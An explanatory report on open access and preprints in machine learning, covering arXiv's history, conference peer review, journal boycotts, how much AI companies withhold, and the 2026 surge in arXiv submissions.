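# Open access and preprints in machine learning: growth, costs and the spread of ideas

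## Preprints, open access and conferences: the basic terms

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs which learn from data. Its researchers mostly put their papers on a free website, often before anyone has reviewed them, and submit them to conferences whose papers are also free to read. In peer review, other researchers judge a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review ends. Open access is a broader term, meaning that anyone can read a paper online for free, often under a licence that permits reuse. The largest preprint server, and the one most machine learning researchers use, is arXiv (pronounced "archive"). It started in 1991, charges neither authors nor readers, and holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and five other subject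 areas.

Most other sciences publish through journals. The terms used to describe open access developed around journals, and they are easiest to understand when applied to a journal paper.

### A paper in a subscription journal

A biologist with a finished manuscript might send it to a subscription journal, whose editor passes it to a few reviewers. They send back criticisms, she revises, and the reviewers may want to see the paper again. Once the editor accepts it, the publisher typesets the article and puts it behind a paywall. The journal doesn't pay the biologist, and readers need a subscription, usually through a university library, or must pay for the single article.

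All this takes months and can take much longer. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about preprints with 15 academics in artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. One had waited almost two years after acceptance for an article to appear online, because of a backlog from the COVID years. Another lost two years on a paper that the venue rejected after a round of minor revision.

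An author can make a journal article free to read in four ways. With green open access, the author publishes in the journal as usual and puts a free copy in a repository such as arXiv, an online archive that serves a university or a discipline. The copy may be the preprint or the postprint, which is the text after peer review; publishers differ in what they permit. With hybrid open access, the publisher makes the article free in a journal that still sells subscriptions to the rest. This usually requires an article processing charge (APC), a fee that the author, their university or their funder pays the publisher for making an accepted article free to read. With gold open access, the journal makes every article free and may also charge an APC. A diamond journal charges neither readers nor authors, and relies on institutional funding, membership schemes and a lot of volunteer work.

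These categories overlap, which affects how articles are counted. In open-access.network's *Pathways to Open Access*, diamond is a subtype of gold. In *The state of OA*, Piwowar, Priem and colleagues (2018) put each article in only one category and gave the publisher's copy precedence, so an article in a gold journal that was also on arXiv counted as gold. A low figure for green in such a count does not mean that few authors use repositories.

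### The same paper in machine learning

A machine learning researcher with a finished manuscript usually aims for one of three large annual conferences: NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The current ICLR round, for the 2027 meeting, is a good example of the steps.

Often the author first uploads the paper to arXiv, where a volunteer moderator checks that it is on topic and of scholarly value. This check, called moderation, is not peer review. The paper normally goes online within a few days, with the authors' names on it. When authors post a paper before the conference's review begins, researchers call it early arXiving. Of the 15 people Zhou and colleagues interviewed, five put all their papers on preprint servers and two had never posted one.

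The conference's copy goes to OpenReview, a website that conferences use to collect submissions and run their reviews. ICLR set the deadline at 25 September 2026. This copy omits the authors' names because the review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and authors do not know who is reviewing it. The same text can meanwhile appear on arXiv with the authors' names. ICLR permits this as long as the submission does not point to the arXiv version. ICML also permits it and tells reviewers not to look for the arXiv version, though it acknowledges that it cannot enforce this rule. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its *Main Track Handbook* that this compromise lets authors date-stamp their work with a public preprint and lets other researchers read it promptly.

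ICLR scheduled its reviews for release on 5 November. Anyone can read them on OpenReview, and during the discussion period anyone with an account could comment under their own name. Authors had until 18 November to respond and revise. Decisions are due on 16 December, just under twelve weeks after the submission deadline. After that, every submission stays online with its authors' names attached, including rejected and withdrawn ones. The NeurIPS *Call For Papers 2026* set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it makes a rejected paper public only if its authors ask.

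Accepted papers go into the proceedings, the conference's collected papers, which are free to read. In the terms used for journals, the arXiv copy is green open access and the proceedings are close to diamond, except that conferences charge people to take part. NeurIPS requires at least one author of each accepted paper to register for the in-person meeting, and ICML requires at least a virtual registration, even from authors who do not attend in person.

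### Why conferences and not journals

In computer science, the conference paper is the main publication, and a journal version may follow. In most other fields, researchers give conference talks on work they plan to publish later in a journal.

*Beyond Journals* (2026), a paper on how Hungary evaluates its computer scientists, cites a German Research Foundation report that names computer science as the only field in which conference papers play a central role. But journals still account for 43% of computer science papers in *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022), against 55% for conferences. The conference share is higher in engineering, at 61% to 37%, though DBLP is a computer science bibliography, so its engineering papers are probably the ones closest to computing. The two fields differ more clearly in rankings. *Learning to Drive on the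 Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) found a computer vision conference at the top of a 2019 ranking for computer science, while conference proceedings filled only four of the top 50 places for electrical engineering.

Computer science journals are ahead of conferences on at least one measure, citations per paper. The totals in the DBLP study work out at about 33 citations for the average journal article and about 15 for the average conference paper.

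In a survey used for a 1994 US National Research Council report, a substantial majority of experimental computer scientists preferred conferences, mainly because they were faster. An undergraduate history thesis by Bouma-Sims attributes the preference more to accident. Early computing was a small field, and meetings kept its members in touch. Researchers in industry cared more about presenting at a national conference than about publishing in a journal. As the field grew, journals could not keep up with the flow of papers, but proceedings had room for them. By the late 1980s, reviewed proceedings circulated about as widely as journals, and subfields that already sent their best work to conferences had little reason to switch. The thesis draws on archives and interviews with only eight professors, which is limited evidence for the history of a discipline, but its account is consistent with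 the survey.

The fixed calendar of conferences may also help. Kim (2018) notes in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* that a conference commits to a deadline and a decision date, usually a few months apart. Kim offers this only as a possible explanation, since publication records cannot show what authors were thinking.

Journals traditionally provide both certification, which means vouching for a paper, and publicity, which means bringing it to people's notice. In *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, Halpern and Parkes (2011) argued that leading conferences already did both in much of computer science, but they were less sure that conferences should. Page limits squeeze out detail, deadlines leave little time for serious revision, and conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers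 do. They wanted public archives such as arXiv to spread papers and journals to certify them, with much faster reviewing than journals then offered. Machine learning did adopt public archives for spreading papers, but conferences still certify them.

### What an arXiv listing certifies

An arXiv listing guarantees little about a paper. It gives the paper a public date, which authors use to show that they had an idea first, and it means that a moderator with an advanced degree in the field let the paper through. Moderators can reject course projects, research proposals, plagiarism and work with no evident originality. Some new submitters also need an endorsement from an established author. Nobody repeats the experiments or checks the proofs line by line, and authors get no feedback.

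Moderators can also move a paper to a different category. Roth (2026), in *How libraries classified physics preprints before arXiv*, describes "general physics" as the category for papers that seem to interest no specialist audience. A physicist who knows this can infer a low opinion of the paper from the label.

The organisers of ICLR, explaining their rules for 2027, wrote that peer reviewers judge a paper's correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) and its significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They said that correctness is mostly objective but often takes a huge amount of work to verify, and that significance is entirely subjective.

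Researchers disagree about how much that extra scrutiny is worth. Ten of the 15 people in the study by Zhou and colleagues worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers, and one of them, a professor with more than thirty years in research, saw "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Yet eleven complained about the quality or strictness of peer review, and eight thought that neither preprints nor reviewed papers were better by default. A sample this small can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Preprints and reviewed papers also overlap heavily. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue.

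### From a mailing list to a nonprofit

Physicists exchanged preprints on paper long before the internet. From the late 1950s, as Roth recounts, the library at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, asked authors for copies and put them on display. Elsewhere, researchers depended on the post and on whether colleagues chose to send them copies.

The electronic version of preprint sharing began in autumn 1989, when Joanne Cohn, a junior string theorist in Princeton, could not get to a meeting at Rutgers University and asked a colleague, Paul Ginsparg, for some of the papers. He emailed her the files, she sent them on to others, and soon people were sending her their own papers. The mailing list grew to a couple of hundred addresses, and Cohn told Physics Today (2021) that she read every paper before passing it on. In the summer of 1991 Ginsparg asked her about automating the list,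 and a day or so later he had scripts to do it.

Ginsparg's server, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, received its first submission on 14 August 1991. In *It was twenty years ago today* (2011), he recalls expecting about 100 papers a year and getting 400 in the first six months. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, by which time printed copies would have circulated, but users wanted the papers kept. He wrote in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that he wanted to remove some of the unfairness of a system in which early access depended on geography and institutional rank.

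The server reached the web within a few years, became arXiv.org in 1998 or 1999 (Ginsparg has given both dates), and moved with him to Cornell University in 2001. It spread from one area of particle physics to the rest of physics, then to mathematics, computer science and beyond. On 1 July 2026 it left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit. Physics Today (2026) reported several reasons. Ginsparg thought that a free exchange for the world's scientists, at arXiv's present scale, was not central to a university's mission. Some donors, especially in Europe and Asia, were uneasy about sending money to Cornell, and Cornell could no longer cover arXiv's deficits. Little has changed so far for authors and readers.

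### Three questions for the evidence

Cohn and Ginsparg wanted a few hundred physicists to see each other's papers on fair terms. Others soon hoped for much more. In the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration* (2002), a group of scholars, librarians and publishers defined open access and predicted that it would "accelerate research", share learning between rich and poor, and bring authors new readers and more impact. They gave no figures, and the people who later looked for some have focused on three questions.

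A preprint appears before the reviewed version, but how much sooner its ideas spread depends on how long the review takes and on whether anybody reads and uses the preprint in the meantime.

Papers that are free to read often collect more citations than comparable papers that are not, a difference researchers call the citation advantage. Free access itself may not cause all of this difference. Some of it may be an early-view effect, where people could read the paper sooner, so it had longer to gather citations. Some may be a selection effect, if better papers or better-known authors are more likely to go online. The clearest way to separate these explanations is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new law, that opens some papers and leaves others closed. Machine learning has few paywalls left for such an event to remove, so much of the best evidence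 comes from other sciences.

Cohn thought her list was democratic because younger and less well-connected people got papers faster than they otherwise would have. She also remembered that so many authors sent her their work because they hoped the leaders of the field would see it. Readers with hundreds of free papers available have to choose among them, and one doctoral student whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed guessed that people read and cite the famous groups.

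## How machine learning came to publish openly, and what its laboratories now withhold

In 2001 machine learning's main journal, *Machine Learning*, still sold subscriptions, like most journals in other sciences. Its publisher, Kluwer Academic Publishers, charged universities $1,050 a year for full access and individuals $120. Researchers campaigned against this model in 2001 and again in 2018, which helped make free publication normal. It probably remains normal today because researchers benefit from posting their papers.

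### The editors who left *Machine Learning*

On 8 October 2001, forty members of the journal's editorial board announced that they had resigned. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sent out their letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also signed it.

The editors wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, a commercial publisher had been a good way to reach readers. The internet had solved that problem, and the subscription fee now mainly kept out a much larger group of potential researchers around the world. The editors thought that authors, who received none of the money, should at least get the widest possible distribution.

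In spring 2000, as Gavaghan recounts in *The future's bright, the future's online*, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). It put every article on its website for free and left the copyright with the authors. MIT Press sold the printed edition. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already been free since 1993, and in 1999 the editors of a logic programming journal had resigned to join one that encouraged authors to distribute their papers online.

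Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, disputed the complaint within a week. In *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (Holte, 2001), he pointed out that the publisher, Kluwer, carried each paper for free on its website from acceptance until it appeared in print, about six months later. Authors could also keep copies on their own websites permanently. In his view, subscribers were paying for a bound archive on good paper, just as buyers of the printed JMLR were. In *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001), the company said that income from established journals paid for new ones, and that it published more than 25 journals in artificial intelligence.

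Holte's point was reasonable for new papers. Once a paper was in print, though, a reader without a subscription could read it free only if its author had posted a copy, whereas JMLR's archive stayed open whatever the author did. Holte also wrote that access had improved dramatically in the previous twelve months, which was after JMLR opened. Competition is a likely reason, though he did not say so.

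Both journals survived. Some of *Machine Learning*'s board members stayed, and Holte was writing for them, though later accounts sometimes say that the entire board resigned. The journal, now owned by Springer, eventually made its papers free one year after publication. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had run *Machine Learning* for six years before he signed the letter, called this a partial victory in Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). He also called JMLR, which spends very little per paper, the field's most prestigious place for journal-length work. He was not a neutral judge, but few people in machine learning would have disagreed.

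### Open submissions and open reviews

JMLR widened access to papers only after they were accepted, and a paper submitted to conferences could still wait a long time for acceptance. Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, call this problem "conference ping-pong". Selective conferences accept only 10% to 30% of submissions, so a good paper may be rejected by one, wait months for the next deadline, and be rejected again. Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, argued in 2009 that this happened even to groundbreaking papers. He wanted all submissions and reviews to be public.

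LeCun and Bengio put the idea into practice at ICLR, which they started in 2013. Anyone could read the submissions during review, and the reviews were public too. ICLR received 67 submissions in its first year and 647 in 2017. Open reviewing clearly didn't deter authors, though some of that growth came from the boom in deep learning, the conference's main subject. For 2018 ICLR kept the open submissions but began hiding authors' names from reviewers, a combination that has caused arguments ever since.

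In 2022 JMLR's organisers tried to reduce the wait for peer review by launching *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that charges neither readers nor authors, takes submissions all year and publishes its reviews on OpenReview. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, but they don't have to judge the paper's importance. A sound but unfashionable paper can therefore get through peer review without waiting for a conference deadline. Halpern and Parkes had called in 2011 for journals to certify papers faster, though most authors still aim for the big conferences first.

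### The pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In 2018 Springer Nature announced a new subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, to begin the following January. Dietterich organised a public pledge, which Oregon State University hosts, not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. The signatories objected to fees for authors as well as subscriptions, whereas the complaint in the 2001 letter was only about charges to readers.

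Dietterich released the pledge on Saturday 28 April, and by Tuesday morning it had 2,160 signatures. By 15 May it had about 3,000, mostly from academic computer scientists, according to Hutson's *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion* (2018).

The journal's staff replied on Twitter that it could coexist with free journals and arXiv by connecting different fields and publishing interdisciplinary work. A spokesperson for the publisher then told Retraction Watch that a selective journal with professional editors needs investment, and that it was fairer to spread the cost among many readers than to charge a few authors. This is a reasonable argument against author fees, but it did little to persuade people who already ran a respected journal on volunteer labour and charged nobody.

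Dietterich hoped that the publisher would either make the journal free or decide there was no business in it. The publisher did neither, and the journal launched on schedule in January 2019. That August the publisher said in *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (Petrowicz, 2019) that the journal was setting new standards for transparency, and pointed to a trial that let authors attach working code to their articles. The journal also encourages authors to post preprints. In late 2020 Springer Nature announced that authors in its Nature-branded journals could pay €9,500 to make an article free to read, a price Kwon reported in *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* therefore became a hybrid journal, charging both subscribers and some authors, although the pledge had rejected both kinds of fee. Its 2021 impact factor, a measure of citations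 per recent article, was the highest of the 144 journals in its category.

The boycott did not stop the journal, which has done well. But the journal has not become the field's "outlet of record", as the signatories said they feared it would. Machine learning researchers still treat NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the main places to publish. The pledge may have helped a little, but those conferences already had that role before anyone signed it.

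### How many papers authors were posting by 2017

A free conference or journal makes a paper free once it is published, but authors may also post it themselves. arXiv's totals can't show whether or when they do, because the totals rise whenever a field grows. Sutton and Gong therefore started from published papers. They listed the 82,427 papers published since 2007 by 63 highly selective conferences in 25 areas of computer science, then looked for each one among the 177,129 papers in arXiv's computer science and statistics sections.

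They counted a match only if the two titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one word. They checked 25 matches by hand, and all were correct. They also checked 25 near-misses, found that 23 were the same paper, and estimated that the rule caught about 94% of true matches.

In 2007, less than 1% of the published papers that Sutton and Gong examined were on arXiv. By 2017, 23% were. The share varied widely by area, from above 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science to close to zero in several others. Some researchers in areas with low shares made their papers available elsewhere. Cryptographers, for example, have their own preprint archive, which Sutton and Gong did not search, and many computer scientists posted papers only on their own websites.

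For 17 of the conferences, Sutton and Gong also compared the date of each arXiv posting with the date on which the conference told authors its decision. The figures for some of the 2017 conferences look like this:

| Conference | Area | Published papers on arXiv | Published papers on arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 65% | 48% |
| STOC | Theory | 64% | 50% |
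| ACL | Language processing | 46% | 9% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 25% | 12% |
| SIGIR | Information retrieval | 21% | 0% |
| SIGGRAPH | Graphics | 9% | 0% |

Of the papers from these conferences that were on arXiv, authors had posted 56% before or during review. Most published papers were not on arXiv at all, so by the counts for the 17 conferences, roughly one published paper in six was public before the decision. The share was about half only in machine learning and theory.

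Conference rules seem to explain some of the differences in timing. ACL made authors declare any arXiv preprint when they submitted, and rejected without review any paper whose preprint was undeclared. Its authors used arXiv a lot, but mostly after acceptance. SIGIR discouraged posting during review, and none of its 77 papers appeared early. AAAI also discouraged it, but half of its arXiv papers were posted before the decision. Sutton and Gong suspect that many authors didn't know about the request.

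The count ended in October 2017, before that year's NeurIPS met, so its 2017 figure for machine learning comes from ICML alone. The shares are probably higher now, at least in language processing, where the rules have loosened. One doctoral student in that field told Zhou and colleagues that he and his co-authors used to wait until a conference had accepted a paper before posting it. They began posting earlier after ACL dropped its ban on posting in the period before submission.

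### Why researchers keep doing it

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics, including seven doctoral students and five professors, for about an hour each. They asked when the academics posted papers, why, and how the culture of their field affected the choice, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

Nine participants in the study described preprinting as what people in their field do. One doctoral student picked up the habit from her adviser, though they never discussed it. Attitudes can be very different in other sciences. Another participant, a postdoc, had wanted to put her master's thesis on a preprint server, but her adviser, who worked in biotechnology, would not let her.

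Even more people, thirteen, gave visibility as a reason. A large conference releases thousands of papers at once, and readers soon tire of them, so one doctoral student liked to post his paper before the conference, when it had less competition. Another said her most cited paper was a preprint of a workshop paper rather than anything she had published at a prestigious venue. An associate professor learned while interviewing a prospective student that the student had already read one of her preprints.

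Some researchers also use arXiv to show that they had an idea first. One interviewee recalled two very similar papers that appeared there two days apart. If either group had waited for a conference decision, the other would have looked like the sole inventor. Another interviewee called arXiv "kind of like an insurance", because other researchers need something to cite and will cite whoever's work is available. Thirteen people discussed the speed of the field in general, but only some of them said they were afraid that someone else would publish their idea first.

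Career concerns add to the pressure to post preprints. Job applicants need to show work that is still under review, and one doctoral student said that for a beginner "even one paper really matters". Distrust of reviewers also discourages waiting. Seven people complained about how long peer review takes, and several were prepared to post work that they thought reviewers might reject. An assistant professor said she would preprint a paper she found interesting even if reviewers rejected it, because by the time they decided, it would be too late to contribute to the discussion.

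The most senior professor in the study was less keen, because Google Scholar tends to show the arXiv version of a paper ahead of the published one and she wanted readers to know that her work had passed peer review.

The sample is small and, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, leans towards doctoral students, who have the most to gain from being noticed, and towards people with strong opinions about publishing. Still, the interviewees' reasons differ sharply from those in the 2001 letter. Jordan and the other editors wrote mostly about readers who were shut out, while most of the interviewees talked about what posting did for them. Only a few brought up paywalls, among them an assistant professor who had had to pay to read her own articles.

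The norm of posting early is probably sturdier because it doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. Once rivals post early, an author who waits loses citations and possibly credit for the idea, so even a researcher who would prefer a slower field has good reason to post early too. But a norm that rests on self-interest will probably weaken when an author's employer gains more from withholding the work.

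### What companies keep back

Publishing a new method brings an academic citations and perhaps a job, but it may help a company's competitors. In pharmaceuticals, a patent can protect a discovery after publication, but Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, says AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gives the example of the architecture behind today's large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid Google to use it. Both comments appear in a Chinese news report, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

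In a preprint, John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how science works, and his team looked at all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper, reviewed or not, only if its first or corresponding author was at the company, which usually means that the company did much of the work. More than half of the companies had no such papers. The rest had 2,077 between them, and OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

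These numbers show that such companies publish little, but not that they publish less than they used to. Many of the 317 presumably sell products built on other people's research and never had much to report. The count excludes large public companies such as Google and Meta, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where AI companies usually announce their models.

The retreat from open publishing is clearest in the laboratories' technical reports. In March 2023 OpenAI posted its GPT-4 technical report on arXiv. The report gave detailed test results but left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. A report like this is open access in the ordinary sense that anyone can read it for free, but another laboratory could not reproduce the work from it.

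Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has also become more guarded about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced a tougher vetting process for papers. Three former scientists said it was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that reflected badly on Google's own models, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Some papers now needed several approvals and had to wait six months, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. That is longer than the entire review process at ICLR or NeurIPS.

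DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put products ahead of research. The new rules gave some scientists a reason to leave. All of this comes from one newspaper's reporting, based mostly on unnamed people, some of whom had left, but DeepMind's reply confirms the general direction of the change.

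Outsiders who study the companies' models can face limits too. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, as Stan (2026) relates in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, attributes a slowdown in the exchange of ideas that helped AI grow to this kind of secrecy. That is plausible, but nobody can count the papers companies decided not to publish, let alone the work others would have built on them.

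### When the stated reason is safety

Some people are glad that laboratories now disclose less. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of GPT-4's release, praised DeepMind for apparently avoiding publicity about its most powerful systems. The writer feared that a race to build more capable AI could kill everyone, and advised anyone determined to do such work to do it somewhere that could keep the results private. On this view, even a paper that looks harmless can do damage if it speeds up the field.

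A narrower argument for withholding applies to findings that someone could use directly as a weapon. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

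They did disclose some facts that defenders need. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Outside researchers can't check the findings, but the US government has briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

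This kind of secrecy is hard to object to in the short run, because a published attack would work at once, while replacing the vulnerable systems will take months or years. But the companies also wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and two of them had already found weaknesses independently. Others can presumably do the same. Withholding the method allows time to replace the systems, and the case for withholding it weakens once they have been replaced. The statement gives no date for publishing the details.

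The same reasoning does not easily extend to ordinary machine learning methods. A new way to train a model has no single flaw that defenders can fix while everyone else waits, so there is no obvious point at which secrecy should end. The method is also worth money, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory is withholding it for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4.

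Ioannidis argues for publishing mainly on grounds of trust, asking how anyone can know that an AI company's claims are true and reproducible without a scientific record of them. In 2015 he was the first to question publicly why Theranos, a blood-testing company later found to be a fraud, had so little peer-reviewed research behind its claims. Other researchers quoted in the Chinese report add that the lack of papers makes it harder to assess AI systems' safety and energy use. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, wants companies to release enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to verify the results and build on them, and doesn't much mind whether they use a journal or a blog. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that both open and secret research could speed up the development of models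 that cause serious social and security problems.

Some laboratories still publish a great deal. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that doesn't depend on selling access to its models, has released its OLMo language models with their training data, code and copies saved at different stages of training. Companies under commercial pressure sometimes publish openly too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that competes directly with the American laboratories, described the training method for its R1 model in detail in a January 2025 preprint and let anyone download the weights, but did not release the training data.

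## The growth of arXiv and its limits on submissions

Researchers as a whole are posting much more, although some AI companies may be publishing less about their models. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, a monthly record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Its volunteer moderators are struggling to keep up. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv tightened its rules five times, mostly to hold back weak papers written with AI.

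### How fast submissions have grown

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced the latest of these rules and gave submission counts for three Septembers. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from those counts.

| Month | Submissions | Annual growth since the previous row | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
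| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% | 2.1 years |

If submissions grow at a steady annual rate g, they double every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At arXiv's long-run rate of about 9%, they would double every eight years. This is close to what happened between 2016 and 2024, but the next doubling took two years.

Most of the acceleration is very recent, so even the two-year average understates the current pace. arXiv received 52% more submissions in October 2026 than in October 2025, when it received 27,692. If submissions kept growing at that rate, they would double in about twenty months.

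arXiv's growth used to be regular enough to forecast. In 2014 Ginsparg used past growth and the number of weekdays in each month to predict when arXiv would first receive more than 10,000 submissions in a month. He correctly predicted October 2016, according to arXiv's *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page showed a total of 2,980,812 submissions on 12 March 2026, after almost 35 years. At September's rate, the next million will take about 25 months.

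### When the growth rate changed

The surge has two obvious explanations. Many more people now do research on AI, and AI tools have made papers in every field quicker to write. Carlo Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, tried to separate the two in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), using only the number of submissions and their dates, categories and author lists. He did not try to detect AI-written text, because detectors are unreliable and go out of date as models change.

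He started with the logarithm of each month's count, since growth at a constant percentage then becomes a straight line. In simplified form, his model is:

ln(submissions) = starting level + growth rate × time + calendar-month effect + w × ln(weekdays ÷ average weekdays) + error

The calendar-month effect accounts for anything that happens every year, such as summer holidays. The weekday term adjusts for months having between 20 and 23 weekdays. Contaldi estimated w at 0.87 for arXiv as a whole, so a month with 23 weekdays gets about 13% more submissions than one with 20.

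The model, fitted to data from January 2010 to November 2022, gives growth of 9.0% a year. Contaldi extended this trend and compared it with later submissions, which were slightly below it in 2023, about 10% above it in 2025 and roughly 30% above it from January to September 2026.

To date the change, he allowed the line to bend at certain months, called knots. He fixed two knots, at April 2020 and April 2021, to account for a surge during the pandemic and the correction that followed. He then tried a third knot at each later month. Because adding bends always improves the fit, he compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter. A lower score is better, and with about 200 months of data, each extra parameter adds about 5 points.

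One extra knot lowered the score by 83, and its best position was the turn of 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A second extra knot, between December 2025 and February 2026, lowered the score by another 41 and moved the first back to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. The fit with one extra knot is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT set off the growth. Adding a third anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the score worse.

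The break in early 2026 is the more reliable of the two. Neighbouring months tend to be similar, so 200 months contain less information than 200 independent observations, but the break remains after correcting for this. It also remains when Contaldi leaves out the record month of September 2026. He is less sure about the break in mid-2022, which he cannot separate from arXiv's recovery after the pandemic.

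### AI research grew first, then mathematics

Contaldi then split the papers by field, fitted a trend to each field's submissions from January 2022 to November 2025, and measured how far submissions had since moved from that trend. The growth columns compare January to September with the same months a year earlier. The non-computing groups exclude papers also listed under computer science.

| Group | Trend, per year | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Distance from trend since December 2025 |
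|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24.2% | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% | −4.9% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 17.7% | 20.0% | 25.3% | +5.5% |
| Everything outside computer science | 8.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% | +17.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 6.1% | 43.6% | +26.5% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 13.3% | 33.6% | +17.7% |
| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 12.1% | 14.3% | +8.8% |
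| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | 19.7% | −3.4% | −12.0% |

Until late 2025, the number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew at about the site's historical rate. arXiv's faster overall growth in those years came entirely from computer science, especially AI. Scientists in other fields had been able to use ChatGPT for three years, and many used it to polish their writing, but it had no visible effect on how many papers they posted. In late 2025, the number of papers they posted also jumped.

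Contaldi concludes that the surge of 2026 is separate from the boom in AI research. This is convincing for mathematics and physics, but less so for machine learning. Computer science growth also rose in 2026, from 24% to 33%, and the field still grew faster than the other fields combined. It looks close to its trend mainly because the trend was already steep. About half of September's papers had a computer science listing, so AI tools may well be adding many papers there that are hard to distinguish from the boom.

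arXiv itself gives a much higher figure for cs.AI. According to Avasthi (2026) and the Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026), it says that submissions to this category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. The two annual growth rates in the table multiply to only a doubling. Contaldi counted every paper listed under cs.AI, including those whose main category is something else. arXiv may have counted only papers sent to cs.AI directly, or included papers it went on to reject, but neither source explains the gap. It is probably safe to say that the category has at least doubled. Gault (2026) applies the sixfold figure to computer science as a whole, which looks like a slip, since Contaldi's rates imply growth of about 65% over the two years.

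### More mathematicians, and more of them writing alone

Monthly submissions in mathematics changed fastest. Until February 2026, they were about 15% higher than a year earlier. The increase reached 46% by June and 108% by September, when arXiv received 8,203 mathematics papers, compared with 3,945 in the previous September.

To find out whether this increase came from more authors or from more papers per author, Contaldi used the fact that the number of papers equals the number of authors, times the papers per author, divided by the authors per paper. Between the two Septembers, the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, and authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09. On a logarithmic scale, where the three contributions add up, the larger number of authors accounts for 67% of the growth, higher output per author for 18% and smaller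 teams for 15%.

The number of people who appeared on more than five mathematics papers in a month rose from three in September 2025 to 53 in September 2026. Part of this increase is due to the larger total number of papers. In random samples of the 2026 papers, each the same size as the 2025 set, about eight people appeared on more than five.

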